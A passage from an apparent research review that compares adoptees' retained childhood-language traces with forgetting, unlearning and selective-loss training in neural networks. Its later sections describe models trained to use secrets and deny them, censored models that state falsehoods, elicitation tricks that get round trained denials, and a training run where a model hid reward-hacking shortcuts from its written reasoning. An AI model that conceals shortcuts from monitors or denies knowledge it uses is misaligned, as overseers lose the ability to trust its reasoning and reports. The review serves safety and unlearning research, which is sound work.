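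In the Netherlands, Jiyoun Choi, Mirjam Broersma and Anne Cutler (2017) trained Dutch-speaking adoptees, aged about 30, who had left Korea at three to five months old, to identify the three kinds of "t" in Korean. Dutch has two. According to *Phonological Feature Abstraction Before 6 Months*, the adoptees learned to identify the three sounds more quickly than other Dutch people did. They also applied the distinction more accurately to "p" and "k" sounds, which had not been part of the training. In a companion study, *Early development of abstract language knowledge* (Choi, Cutler and Broersma, 2017), Korean listeners rated the participants' pronunciation before and after the listening practice. The adoptees' pronunciation improved more than that of the Dutch controls. They could not have been recovering old speech habits, because they had left Korea before they could speak. They seem to have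 kept from infancy a way of sorting sounds, which helped with both listening and speaking.

Ordinary language classes have given weaker results. Oh, Au and Jun tested students in the second week of a beginners' Korean course in Minnesota. Twelve were adoptees, all but one of whom had left Korea by their first birthday, and 13 had no childhood exposure to Korean. The students heard two words that differed only in their first consonant, then heard a second speaker repeat one of them and said which it was. Guessing would be right half the time. The adoptees scored 85% on two of the three consonant types, while their classmates scored 70% and 74%. On the third type, the adoptees scored 75% and their classmates 77%. The overall difference was not statistically significant. Since nobody had tested the adoptees before the course, their advantage may have existed before any relearning.

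A larger follow-up, which included 11 of the same adoptees, was meant to fill that gap by adding adoptees who had never taken Korean. There were 12 native speakers and 19 people in each of the other groups. Adoptees in the course scored 81%, their classmates without childhood exposure 77%, adoptees outside the course 69% and native speakers 95%. Oh and colleagues read the difference between 81% and 69% as a sign that two weeks of classes had reawakened an infant memory. But the adoptees did not score significantly higher than their classmates, and classes may help any beginner. To measure savings, the study would also have needed a group with neither childhood exposure nor classes. If that group had scored 65%, for example, the classes would have added 12 points with or without childhood exposure, which would mean there were no savings. Park (2014), in *Korean adoptees in Sweden*, also found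 that adoptees relearning Korean did better than Swedish learners, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Oh, Au and Jun explain the conflict with Pallier's results by distinguishing storage strength, which depends on how well someone first learned something, from retrieval strength, which depends on current use. Retrieval strength falls without practice, so a memory can be intact but unreachable, much as in Paradis's activation threshold hypothesis. On this account, Pallier's adoptees failed because hardly any of them had started to relearn Korean. The results of Singh and colleagues fit this account well, but those from the Chinese adoptees fit it less well, because their brains responded to tones without any relearning. Age and the type of sound may matter too. Researchers would have to retrain Pallier's participants to tell whether they had lost their Korean or just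 couldn't retrieve it.

### Sounds, words and grammar

Nearly all of these traces are of sounds. Stringer finds little evidence that people retain words or grammar for long from a language they lost in childhood. Kenneth Hyltenstam and colleagues (2009) compared adoptees from Korea with native Swedes, all of them adults studying Korean in Sweden. The Swedes were better at judging Korean grammar but no better at telling its sounds apart, and a third of the adoptees distinguished sounds better than the best Swede. The Swedes had studied for 4.1 years on average and the adoptees for 2.1, which could explain the Swedes' lead in grammar but makes the adoptees' performance on sounds more impressive.

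Au, Knightly and colleagues (2002), in *Overhearing a Language During Childhood*, looked for the same split in people who had mostly listened. They screened about 200 students in second-year Spanish classes in Los Angeles and found 11 who had overheard Spanish as young children but had spoken almost none before they began lessons at about 14. Each had heard it for at least several hours a week during at least three of their first six years. The study compared them with ten native speakers and with 12 classmates who had no regular childhood exposure but had taken Spanish for about the same number of years.

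Au and colleagues measured accent partly by the delay between the release of a "p", "t" or "k" and the start of vocal cord vibration, which is typically 30 to 50 milliseconds longer in English than in Spanish. They also checked whether speakers softened "b", "d" and "g" between vowels, as Spanish requires. To test grammar, they had participants describe coloured pictures and checked whether adjectives and articles agreed with nouns. Participants also judged whether 66 recorded sentences were grammatical.

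| Measure | Native speakers | Overhearers | Other learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in word-initial "p", "t", "k" | 19.3 ms | 19.6 ms | 36.2 ms |
| "b", "d", "g" softened within words | 72% | 63% | 23% |
| Accent rating for "p", "t", "k" (1 to 5) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Correct gender agreement | 93% | 70% | 68% |
| Correct number agreement | 92% | 88% | 85% |
| Correct grammar judgments | 94% | 64% | 63% |

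Overhearing Spanish as children had given the students a much better accent but no measurable advantage in grammar. Within the group, those who had heard more Spanish did not have better accents, but there were only 11 people and the estimates of their childhood exposure were rough, so the amount they heard may still matter. The overhearers also kept hearing some Spanish after the age of six, which may have maintained part of the benefit.

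*Salvaging a Childhood Language* (2008) added people who had spoken Spanish as their native language before the age of seven and then hardly at all until about 14. It reports that both these childhood speakers and the overhearers had better accents than ordinary learners. The childhood speakers also did better on grammar than either other group, although they were far from native level. The overhearers' poor grammar is therefore weak evidence that grammar fades faster than sound, because they may never have learned enough grammar for any to remain.

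The result also doesn't contradict the evidence from Nain, because the Los Angeles overhearers understood less of their language than the high-comprehension group in Nain did of theirs. The overhearers could translate only 22% of a list of children's slang terms, compared with 88% for native speakers.

How much of a language people keep also depends on their age when they lose contact with it. Stringer and Kathleen Bardovi-Harlig argue that a person's vocabulary becomes stable at about eight to ten, and that a child who loses all contact before then loses the language catastrophically. People who lose contact later keep much more. Stringer cites two studies of German speakers who had kept a remarkable amount of grammar after decades of disuse, though they had lost many words. *First Language Attrition and Dominance* describes an immigrant who had had no contact with their first language for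 50 years. A researcher interviewed this person every two or three months for four years, and their hesitations and grammatical errors decreased. So the finding that sounds outlast everything else applies to languages lost early in life.

### A speech recogniser that changes language

In the human studies, researchers cannot establish exactly what an adoptee knew before the move, or remove part of the brain to see whether the advantage in relearning disappears. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, did the equivalent of both with speech recognition models. They trained networks of 109 million parameters to transcribe French, German or English, using about 1,000 hours of recordings for each language. Each network has a 12-layer encoder that turns sound into internal states and a decoder that turns those states into text.

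In the main example, a model trained on German for 8,400 updates, after which it got about 14% of words wrong when transcribing German. Plantinga and colleagues then switched the training data to French and kept all the weights. They compared this German-first model with a French-only model, and with a model that had learned English before French, to check whether any earlier language would help. Developers normally lower the learning rate late in training, but Plantinga and colleagues did not, because the smaller changes alone could have preserved traces of the earlier language.

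To track the loss of German, the researchers connected the changing encoder to the decoder from before the switch and measured how often it correctly predicted the next piece of a German word. After 4,000 updates on French, accuracy had fallen to 25.9%. The decoder scored 25.4% on shuffled inputs, so by then it was predicting from the preceding text and making almost no use of the sound. The model's final accuracy in French was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for the French-only model.

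A fall to chance on this test shows only that the old decoder could no longer use the encoder's states. The states could still have contained information about German that training on French had rearranged.

Plantinga and colleagues next looked for such information with a probe trained to identify German phonemes, the distinct sounds of the language. All the models did best in layers 5 to 8. The German-first model outperformed the French-only model in layers 1 to 8, especially in the lowest four, but not in the top four. The English-first model also did better than the French-only model in the lowest layers, presumably because English and German share many sounds. Across six combinations of languages, however, experience of the tested language itself helped further in the lower and middle layers.

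A second method compared how models represent speech internally. Plantinga and colleagues ran 500 German recordings through two models, calculated how similar each model's internal states were for every pair of recordings, and measured how well the two sets of similarities agreed. They scored this agreement on a scale where 100% was the level between two models trained on the same language and 0% was the level between a German-only and a French-only model. The German-first model still scored 8.3% when compared with a German-only model, and its score stopped falling after about 15,000 updates on French. The English-first model scored 6.3%, and the confidence intervals overlapped, so most of this trace may come from training on any Germanic language.

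On average, the trace was strongest after about 5,000 to 6,700 updates on the first language and weakened slightly with longer training, so more German did not always leave a stronger trace. Models that went from English to French were an exception. In all cases, the trace was concentrated in the lowest four layers.

Finally, the models learned German again. The German-first model reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only model and 12.8% fewer than the English-first model. For every 1,000 steps the French-only model needed, the German-first model needed 857 and the English-first model about 983. Almost all of the savings came from the earlier training in German, even though the English-first model had shown a similar trace in its internal states. The size of such a trace is evidently a poor guide to how much it speeds up relearning.

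To find out which layers produced the savings, Plantinga and colleagues swapped blocks of layers between the German-first and French-only models, trained each briefly on French so it could adapt to its new layers, and then trained both on German. Swapping the lowest layers shrank the German-first model's advantage the most, which links the surviving states to that model's advantage in relearning German.

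Plantinga and colleagues think the lowest layers keep their traces because changing how a network registers basic features of sound would disrupt every layer that uses those features, so later training tends to reuse them. They cite a parallel in vision, where networks that started on blurred images never fully recovered their accuracy, while networks that started on upside-down images did. A common explanation for adoptees' traces is that the brain becomes less able to change after a sensitive period early in life. These models produced similar traces without any programmed loss of flexibility, so such a loss is not needed to explain them, though it may still contribute in people. The experiments covered one type of network and three related languages, and they tested only low-level sound processing.

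### What other networks keep

Text models also lose a first language quickly. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, trained small models on English and then on German or Finnish. By the end, the models had lost almost all their English, measured by how well they predicted English text. In runs that started with German or Finnish and switched to English, eight times as much training did not protect the first language. Mixing first-language text into the later training prevented the loss completely. So did a penalty on changing the weights that mattered most for the first language, but the stronger the penalty, the worse the models learned the second language.

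One result from Constantinescu and colleagues may be a sign of savings. English scores fell less on GLUE, a set of tasks in which the model is trained on English examples before being tested, than on grammar tests with no further training. The researchers attribute the difference to the renewed English training. They did not set out to measure savings, and doing so properly would require comparing these models with ones that had never seen English before the GLUE tasks.

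Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, trained speech models on recordings of parents talking to small children. They tested the models on English sounds with the same kind of task that Oh, Au and Jun gave to adoptees. After the switch to Japanese or French, performance fell most in the models that had trained longest on English. Models that had trained only briefly on English got better at its sounds while learning the other language. These results are compatible with the savings that Plantinga and colleagues found, since Koga and colleagues measured performance without relearning. They also show that a model can improve on the sounds of one language by training on another, so a good score on a "lost" language isn't always evidence of memory.

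A different test comes closer to comprehension without expression. People and language models are more likely to use a sentence structure they have just encountered, an effect called structural priming. In *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained small text models on one language and then only on another. The models became very poor at predicting the first language. Yet several of them still gave a higher probability to a sentence in the second language when it followed a first-language sentence with the same structure. For example, a passive sentence in the first language made a passive in the second more likely.

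The effect survived in all the models that paired English with Dutch or Spanish, but mostly disappeared with Polish and Greek. It was also weaker than in models that continued to train on both languages. Arnett and colleagues conclude that the models retained some grammar shared by the two languages. But a model trained on Dutch might also handle some English simply because the languages are alike, as a Swede can follow Norwegian. Comparing the English-Dutch models with a model trained only on Dutch would distinguish between the two explanations.

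### Relearning some items and recovering others

Savings concern the material that someone studies again. Early work on neural networks found that relearning part of the lost material also brought back items that were not in the retraining. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described a small network that had learned to connect written words with sets of features representing their meanings. The pairings were arbitrary, so one gave no clue to another. They damaged the network by randomly changing its connections, then retrained it on all but a few of the words. It relearned faster than it had first learned, and its performance on the omitted words improved too.

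In 1987, Hinton and David Plaut found a similar effect in a network that had forgotten because of new learning rather than damage. Each connection had a slow weight, which stored lasting knowledge, and a fast weight, which changed quickly and then decayed. After the network learned new associations that interfered with an earlier set, retraining it on part of the earlier set also improved its performance on the rest. The fast weights temporarily cancelled much of the interference, even for associations that were not retrained.

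This happens because a network stores many associations in the same connections. Suppose a network has only two weights, both equal to 1. It answers question A by adding the weights, which gives the correct answer, 2. It answers question B by doubling the first weight and adding the second, which gives the correct answer, 3. If damage reduces the weights to 0.5 and 0.4, the answers become 0.9 and 1.4. Retraining on A alone raises both weights by the same amount, because both contribute equally to its answer. When they reach 1.05 and 0.95, the answer to A is correct again, and the answer to B has risen to 3.05 even though the retraining did not include B.

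With different damage, B could recover less or even get worse. But if the damage is random and the two questions share connections, repairing one reduces the expected error on the other. Arbitrary pairings can therefore benefit, as they did in Hinton and Sejnowski's network. Nobody in the human studies recovered forgotten Korean words by practising consonants. The nearest result is that Choi's adoptees, trained on "t" sounds, also improved on "p" and "k", but those sounds follow the same three-way pattern, so the adoptees could have been applying a general rule.

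### How far the comparison with unlearned models goes

The human and network studies both support the conclusion that a learner can fail every test of present knowledge and still have an advantage when training starts again, as the adoptees from India and the German-first speech model did. This conclusion applies directly to unlearning. To detect the advantage, researchers need a comparison with learners who never had the knowledge and have had the same retraining. One such comparison may not be enough, because experience with similar material or a few lessons can look like a memory of the material itself, as the English-first model and the Minnesota course show.

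The way the knowledge was lost is less comparable. An adoptee stops hearing one language and spends years learning another. The German-first model likewise learned French without any training that specifically penalised German. Unlearning is usually much shorter and targets chosen knowledge. It might damage a fact more thoroughly than replacement would, because it acts on that fact directly, or less, because it can stop as soon as the model no longer gives the answer, leaving most of the network as it was. The studies of adoptees can't show which happens.

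These studies also mostly concern a skill. A child uses the sounds of a language in every sentence, and in Plantinga and colleagues' account those sounds survive because so much else depends on them. Little depends on the fact that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, so that account gives no reason to expect the fact to survive. The meaning of a foreign word is more like such a fact, because the link between word and meaning is also mostly arbitrary. The best human evidence for the survival of single facts therefore comes from the work with missionaries and students, who had learned the languages as second languages. For words from a language lost in early childhood, the evidence comes largely from TJ.

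Real savings may still be small. Learning German in 14.3% fewer steps shows that the German-first model had kept something, but it could not have given a user a useful German transcription before retraining. Any measurable savings may matter to a company that must erase someone's data, because they show that training on the data left a trace. A developer worried about weapons has more reason to measure how much training the model needs before it gives a correct and complete answer. A model that needs 860 steps instead of 1,000 is only slightly easier to misuse than one that never had the knowledge, while a model that needs ten steps has kept nearly all of it. The effect in Hinton's networks is a greater concern for such a developer, because an attacker who has some of the forgotten material could use it to recover other answers.

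## Models trained to take in information without stating it

Unlearning methods start with a model that already states a fact. A developer can also intervene earlier, by training a model to read material without training it to write that material. The result should resemble the childhood overhearers of Labrador, who grew up hearing relatives speak Inuttitut, more than people who once spoke the language and stopped. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) trained models this way in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. Their experiments are the most direct test of whether a model can understand material it has not learned to express.

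### How selective loss works

In ordinary training, a language model learns to predict each token from the text before it, then uses that token as context for predicting the text after it. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) studies the effect of separating these two roles. Wang and colleagues label some tokens as high-risk, such as toxic words or people's names. The model still reads these tokens as context, but they contribute differently to the training loss than other tokens do.

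| Token | Contribution to the loss | Effect on the token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −log p | Raises it |
| High-risk, masked version | 0 | No direct effect |
| High-risk, penalised version | −log(1 − p) | Lowers it |

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token before reading it, and the logarithm is natural.

One answer in TOFU, the dataset of invented authors, reads "Roshni Rahman is best known for her work in the genre of Chick Lit". If each word is one token, the two tokens of the name are high-risk and the other 12 are not. If the model gives "Rahman" a probability of 0.5 after "Roshni", ordinary training adds a loss of 0.69 and pushes the probability up, while the masked version adds no loss for that token. The penalised version also adds 0.69 but pushes the probability down. This push weakens as the probability falls, and at a probability of 0.01 the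 penalty is only 0.01.

All three kinds of training treat "Chick" the same way. If the model gives that word a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.0, and training adjusts the weights to make the word more probable. The phrase just before it could introduce any author's genre, so only the name indicates which genre comes next. To predict "Chick" better, the model has to use "Roshni Rahman", even though it isn't trained to write that name.

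This approach doesn't require comprehension and expression to occupy different parts of the model. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), researchers looked for such a division by switching off one component at a time and comparing the damage to each ability. They withdrew their overall statistic because the two scores shared a term that could explain the link between them.

### Recognising toxic comments

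A company might want a model that can recognise abuse, so that it can moderate a forum, but that doesn't write abuse itself. Wang and colleagues tested their method for this problem on OLMo 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers had filtered toxic text out of the pretraining data and released versions of the model from different points in training. Wang and colleagues took a version from near the end of training and repeated the last 1,020 updates, about 4 billion tokens, after replacing about 5% of the text with Reddit documents that had failed the filter.

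A classifier rated each Reddit sentence as definitely toxic (34 million tokens in total), possibly toxic (81 million) or harmless (97 million). The masked version removed the loss on both toxic categories. The penalised version applied its penalty only to the definitely toxic tokens, because penalising the possibly toxic ones made the model slightly worse. Wang and colleagues compared these versions with three other models: the original OLMo, one trained only on the harmless Reddit sentences, and one trained normally on all of them.

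To measure expression, they had each model continue 2,000 prompts and used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1. To measure comprehension, they trained probes on the models' final internal states to tell toxic comments from harmless ones, with 8,000 comments for training and 2,000 for testing. The probe score was the chance that a probe would rank a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

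The model trained normally on all the Reddit text had the highest toxicity scores. The original OLMo had the lowest toxicity scores but also the lowest probe scores. Training on harmless Reddit sentences did not improve the probe scores, so familiarity with Reddit's style was not enough to raise them. Both selective-loss models had higher probe scores and lower toxicity scores than the normally trained model, and they kept both advantages after further training to follow instructions.

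Comprehension was better in models that had never been trained to predict toxic words. Wang and colleagues note that with masking, training shapes the internal states for a toxic word only to help predict low-risk text. In a normally trained model, those states must also help predict toxic text, which could make them less useful for recognition.

In a smaller series of runs with 20 to 320 million toxic tokens, adding toxic text improved the masked model's recognition but also made its output somewhat more toxic, though much less than normal training did. The penalised version predicted harmless Reddit text less well than the masked version. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 17.9, compared with 17.1 for the masked version and 18.8 for the original OLMo.

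### Answering questions about authors without naming them

The second experiment tested comprehension through the model's answers instead of probes. Wang and colleagues labelled the names of TOFU's invented authors as high-risk and fine-tuned OLMo 1B on the dataset's answers without the questions. They then asked the model the questions and counted the responses that contained any invented author's first or last name. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each response was fully correct, and whether it contained any correct information not already in the question.

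| Model | Responses with a name | Fully correct | Some correct information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo 1B | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary training | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked names | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Penalised names | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

When asked what Roshni Rahman is best known for, the original OLMo generated a description of an Indian actress, model and producer. The masked model's answer began "She is best known for writing books in the genre of Chick Lit". Both selective-loss models tended to use a pronoun or omit the subject where the normally trained model might use a name.

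The original model got 3.5% of answers fully correct by guessing. Above that baseline, masked training produced 70% of the gain that ordinary training did, and penalised training produced 76%. Results varied by about two points between runs, so the gap between masked and penalised training is weak evidence that one works better than the other, but both models clearly learned less than the ordinarily trained one.

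The models had therefore learned to connect facts with names that they rarely wrote. But their responses still included the facts and left out only the names, which the questions usually supplied. The original OLMo had never encountered these authors, yet it used a name in more than half its responses because it copied names from the questions. The fall to 4.1% mainly shows that the masked model had stopped repeating those names.

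A separate question is whether the model could produce a name that was missing from the question. One of the invented authors, Evelyn Desmet, is the child of a counsellor and a professor. A tester could describe those parents and see whether the model produces that name more readily than the original OLMo does. Wang and colleagues did not run this test or check whether further training would bring the names back.

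### Whether the withheld names could return

An experiment at OpenAI suggests what a test with questions might find. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to turn rough emails into formal ones. Some of the formal emails ended with a four-digit code, which always counted towards the loss. When the rough email also contained the code during training, the models copied it correctly but could not recall it once the researchers removed it from the rough email, even after many repetitions in training. When the rough email left the code out during training, the models had to predict it from the sender's name and the message, and recall could become reliable.

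Models that had only practised copying a secret could therefore produce little of it when questioned later. They also needed practice producing it from something else. A model gets neither kind of practice with a masked name, so it probably can't produce the name from a description. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result for whole questions. An attack that recovered users' questions from a fine-tuned model stopped working when the fine-tuning computed no loss on those questions.

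The penalised version is riskier in this respect because its training acts on the name directly. One TOFU answer describes the author as raised by a counsellor and a professor, and then gives the name Evelyn Desmet. The penalty trains the model not to write that name after that description. An unusually low probability for the name would then be a trace of the training data, as with a negative residual access.

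Counting the names a model writes could miss such a trace. Schwarzschild and colleagues instead ranked the true code by probability among all 10,000 possible codes, which can reveal a preference too weak to change the output. The same could be done with a list of invented names, though results from a small test might not hold in a large one. In one of the researchers' models, codes that appeared only twice in training were detectable when other codes appeared up to 64 times. When every code appeared twice, the signal was no stronger than for codes absent from training.

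There is also some evidence on relearning, from medical text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) pretrained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. In some, they masked the loss on medical tokens, as Wang and colleagues had done with names. In others, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder so that the model never read it. They then fine-tuned both kinds on medical text until the models predicted it as well as a normally trained model. At the largest size, the masked model needed less than a quarter as many tokens as the placeholder model, and a model that had undergone unlearning with RMU needed a third as many as the masked one.

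The placeholder model is close to a reference model, because it had read almost no medical text. The difference in relearning between it and the masked model is therefore a form of savings, and suggests that reading text without practising it makes the text easier to learn later. However, the placeholders also broke up the surrounding sentences, which may itself have slowed relearning. Rathi and Radford measured relearning of a whole field of knowledge, so their result can't show how quickly a model would relearn one name.

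Their masked models also learned much less from the masked text than Wang's did. Models trained with either kind of filtering scored close to chance on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance and licensing exams. Probes could still distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as in a normal model, but they did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

The difference probably comes from what the researchers masked. Wang and colleagues masked only the names, which the models needed to predict the facts that followed. Rathi and Radford masked the medical facts themselves, so their models could predict most of the remaining text without understanding them. A model seems to learn from masked text only what it needs to predict the rest.

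### Models trained to use a secret and deny it

A model trained with selective loss gets no practice in stating the name, but it isn't taught to deny knowing it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information in their answers and to deny having it when asked.

The researchers trained three kinds of model. The first, based on Gemma 2 9B, plays a guessing game in which it gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever writing it. The word appears nowhere in the training data, so the model has to infer it from example hints. The second kind, also based on Gemma, has one copy that gives advice suited to a woman and another that gives advice suited to a man, but both say they have no information about the user's gender. The third, based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, follows an encoded instruction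 in its prompt, such as one to reply in Polish, but refuses to reveal it.

Before trying to recover the secrets, Cywiński and colleagues checked that the models used them. They gave the gender models questions with two answers, where the right one depended on the user's gender. They asked the guessing-game models to give hints for any word, to see whether the models would choose the secret one. The trained models did about as well as ordinary models that had the secret in their prompt, while ordinary models without it performed at or near chance.

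A second, smaller model then tried to guess each secret from the first model's responses. The most successful methods changed the form of the conversation so that the trained denial no longer applied. With them, the smaller model succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and on the user's gender, where random guessing would be right half the time. They worked poorly on the secret word because training had made that English word very improbable, but asking for it in another language improved the results.

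Methods that read the models' internal states also helped, but less. They were inherently at a disadvantage when someone asked for the secret directly, because a model can refuse without retrieving the answer. Finding nothing in the states during a refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Testers need a question that the model can't answer correctly without it, such as one about health where the right advice depends on gender.

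The training data can also make these methods look better than they are. In an earlier draft of the study, nearly all the training examples for the secret-word and gender models involved the secret. This biased the models' internal states towards the secret and made the secret word unrealistically easy to find. Cywiński and colleagues corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. Other experiments that implant a fact with a small, narrow dataset and then look for it inside the model could have the same problem.

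These models are good evidence that training can stop a model from directly stating information that it still uses. But they reveal more than a receptive bilingual does. The hints often give away the secret word, and anyone who talked to the gender model long enough could work out which gender it assumed. The secrets also came from a single round of fine-tuning. Cywiński and colleagues expect that secrets learned through longer, more varied training could be spread more widely through a model and harder to find.

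### Released models that misstate sensitive facts

Some companies release models trained to avoid certain subjects, so researchers can study withheld knowledge without implanting it for an experiment. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) examined open models from Chinese companies. When asked about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, for example, these models often refuse to answer, change the subject or make false statements.

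The main tests used two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Casademunt and colleagues generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects, asked one of the models each question five times and kept 100 of those it answered least accurately. They used ten to develop their methods and 90 for the final tests. To decide what a good answer should contain, they collected more than 1,500 facts from the answers of an OpenAI model without the Qwen models' restrictions, then had a Google model check them. For a question about how people in China remember the Tiananmen protests, the facts included candles and the image of Tank Man, the protester who stood in front of a column of tanks.

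When asked how policies in Xinjiang have affected Uyghur traditions, Qwen3 usually answers that the government has always protected them, but occasionally it gives an accurate account. It is unlikely to get specific details right by chance, so these answers suggest that it learned the facts and that later training made it less likely to state them.

Fine-tuning provides stronger evidence. Casademunt and colleagues trained the models on honest answers about unrelated matters. These answers taught the models nothing about Tiananmen or Xinjiang, but the models became more truthful on the sensitive subjects. Giving a model examples of its own truthful answers to ordinary questions had a similar effect. The extra facts must have come from what the models already knew.

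The models could also recognise their own false statements. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a model one of its answers and asked whether the answer was truthful, the model did nearly as well as an unrestricted one. Of the findings on released models, this is the closest to understanding something without expressing it, because the model can judge a claim correctly without having to state the true version.

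No method removed all the false answers. Some of those that remained may come from pretraining, if the pretraining text included official accounts of these events alongside others. To distinguish these from false answers caused by suppression, researchers would need a version of Qwen3 with the same pretraining but without the training that restricts its answers.

Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones they always refused, so the occasional true answers are partly a result of this selection. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes another study on the same kinds of subjects, which sorts answers into truthful, deceptive and refused, then drops the refusals. Both studies therefore reveal more about models that misstate facts than about models that refuse to answer. Casademunt and colleagues expect that it would be easier to get answers to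 questions a model always refuses, because existing methods can weaken a model's general tendency to refuse.

### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

Training can also separate what a model does from what it writes about doing it. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how the model reached its answer. They look especially for reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

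Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

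At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, apparently in fewer or different words, although counting only the words would have suggested that the penalty was working. The penalty probably caused the change, because in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

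This run shows that a penalty can make a model write less about a behaviour without making the behaviour any rarer. It can't show what happens to a fact when training penalises stating it, because the run concerned behaviour rather than stored facts.

Such a penalty doesn't always have this effect. In an experiment described in *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI used a second model to read agents' reasoning and included its verdict in the reward. With light training, the agents became more capable and behaved better. *predicting when rl training breaks chain of thought* reports that reasoning became less informative in some earlier studies but not in others.

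Developers may also create this pressure without knowing it. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that while it was training Mythos, a technical error exposed about 8% of the model's written reasoning to the reward calculation. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

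## Asking an unlearned model in another language or in other words

A tester can look for knowledge that a model no longer states by translating or rewording the question, without changing the weights. The new version gives the model no new information about the answer, so if the model produces an answer that it could not have guessed or worked out, the fact must still be in its weights. A failure to answer is much weaker evidence that the fact is gone, because the model may never have been able to answer the question in that form. Tests in other languages are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the model could do in those languages before unlearning.

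### What models could do before unlearning

Models can often understand a question in a language they cannot answer in. Xiang and colleagues' Qwen model, which had learned a set of facts in English, scored 61 points higher on German questions when told to reply in English. The same instruction added 27 to 30 points for questions in Chinese, Russian and Turkish. A model that had learned the facts in Chinese gained only 10 to 12 points when told to reply in Chinese. Gemma 2 9B, which also learned the facts in English, scored 86% on German questions without any such instruction, but only 12% on Chinese ones.

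Skow and colleagues measured this gap on a larger scale. They translated TOFU into 174 combinations of language and script, more than half of them in languages with little text available for training. They then fine-tuned three small open models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2) in 27 languages, one language at a time. When the question and answer were both in the training language, fine-tuning raised the average probability of the correct answer by 0.82. The rise was 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and 0.09 when both were.

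The figure of 0.47 may overstate how well the models understood the questions. Testers feed in the correct answer token by token, so a model may be able to complete a memorised sentence from its first few words, whatever the question was. Xiang and colleagues' result doesn't have this weakness, because they scored what the model wrote.

The figure of 0.09 combines a gain of 0.14 for Tiny Aya with a gain of only 0.03 for Llama. A tester who translated both the question and the answer would have found little knowledge in most of the Llama models even before unlearning.

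### Unlearning in English and asking in other languages

Before these experiments, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan had translated prompts to recover some abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed, such as learning a task from examples in the prompt. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2023), they proposed that a model infers from the prompt what kind of task it faces, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. Most of that data is in English, so a prompt in another language resembles it less. They studied general abilities, whereas a test of unlearning has to show whether particular facts come back.

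Xiang and colleagues ran that test with TOFU in five languages. In each run they trained a model, in one language only, to answer "I don't know" to the 40 questions about two of the invented authors, then asked it the questions in all five. They repeated this with five different pairs of authors. Another model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, and human raters agreed with its judgments 89% of the time.

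The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's scores before and after unlearning in English. One version of the model had learned the facts only in English, and the other had learned them in all five languages.

| Language of the question | Learned in English: before | After | Learned in all five: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 3% | 95% | 7% |
| German | 11% | 4% | 95% | 50% |
| Turkish | 10% | 6% | 92% | 43% |
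| Russian | 15% | 6% | 97% | 78% |
| Chinese | 14% | 10% | 100% | 92% |

For the model that learned the facts in English, the score on German questions fell from 11% to 4%. This is weak evidence that unlearning in English also worked in German, because the model answered few German questions correctly even before unlearning. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which a model that had never seen the facts would also make. A translated question can recover only what the model could express in that language before unlearning, so we can infer little from a low score afterward if the score was already low.

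The model that learned the facts in all five languages allows a fairer test. After unlearning in English, it still answered 92% of the Chinese questions, 78% of the Russian ones, and about half of the German and Turkish ones. Nobody could guess 92% of the answers about invented authors, so the model still had the facts. Unlearning in all five languages at once lowered every score to about 1% or less.

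Xiang and colleagues chose the languages to separate the effect of language family from that of script. German shares both with English, Turkish shares only the alphabet, Russian shares only the family, and Chinese shares neither. In the five-language model, access fell most in German and Turkish, the two written in Latin letters. A single run with Gemma also left the most access in Chinese (79%) and Russian (58%). Four languages are too few to be sure of the cause, especially as pretraining data also contains very different amounts of text in each language.

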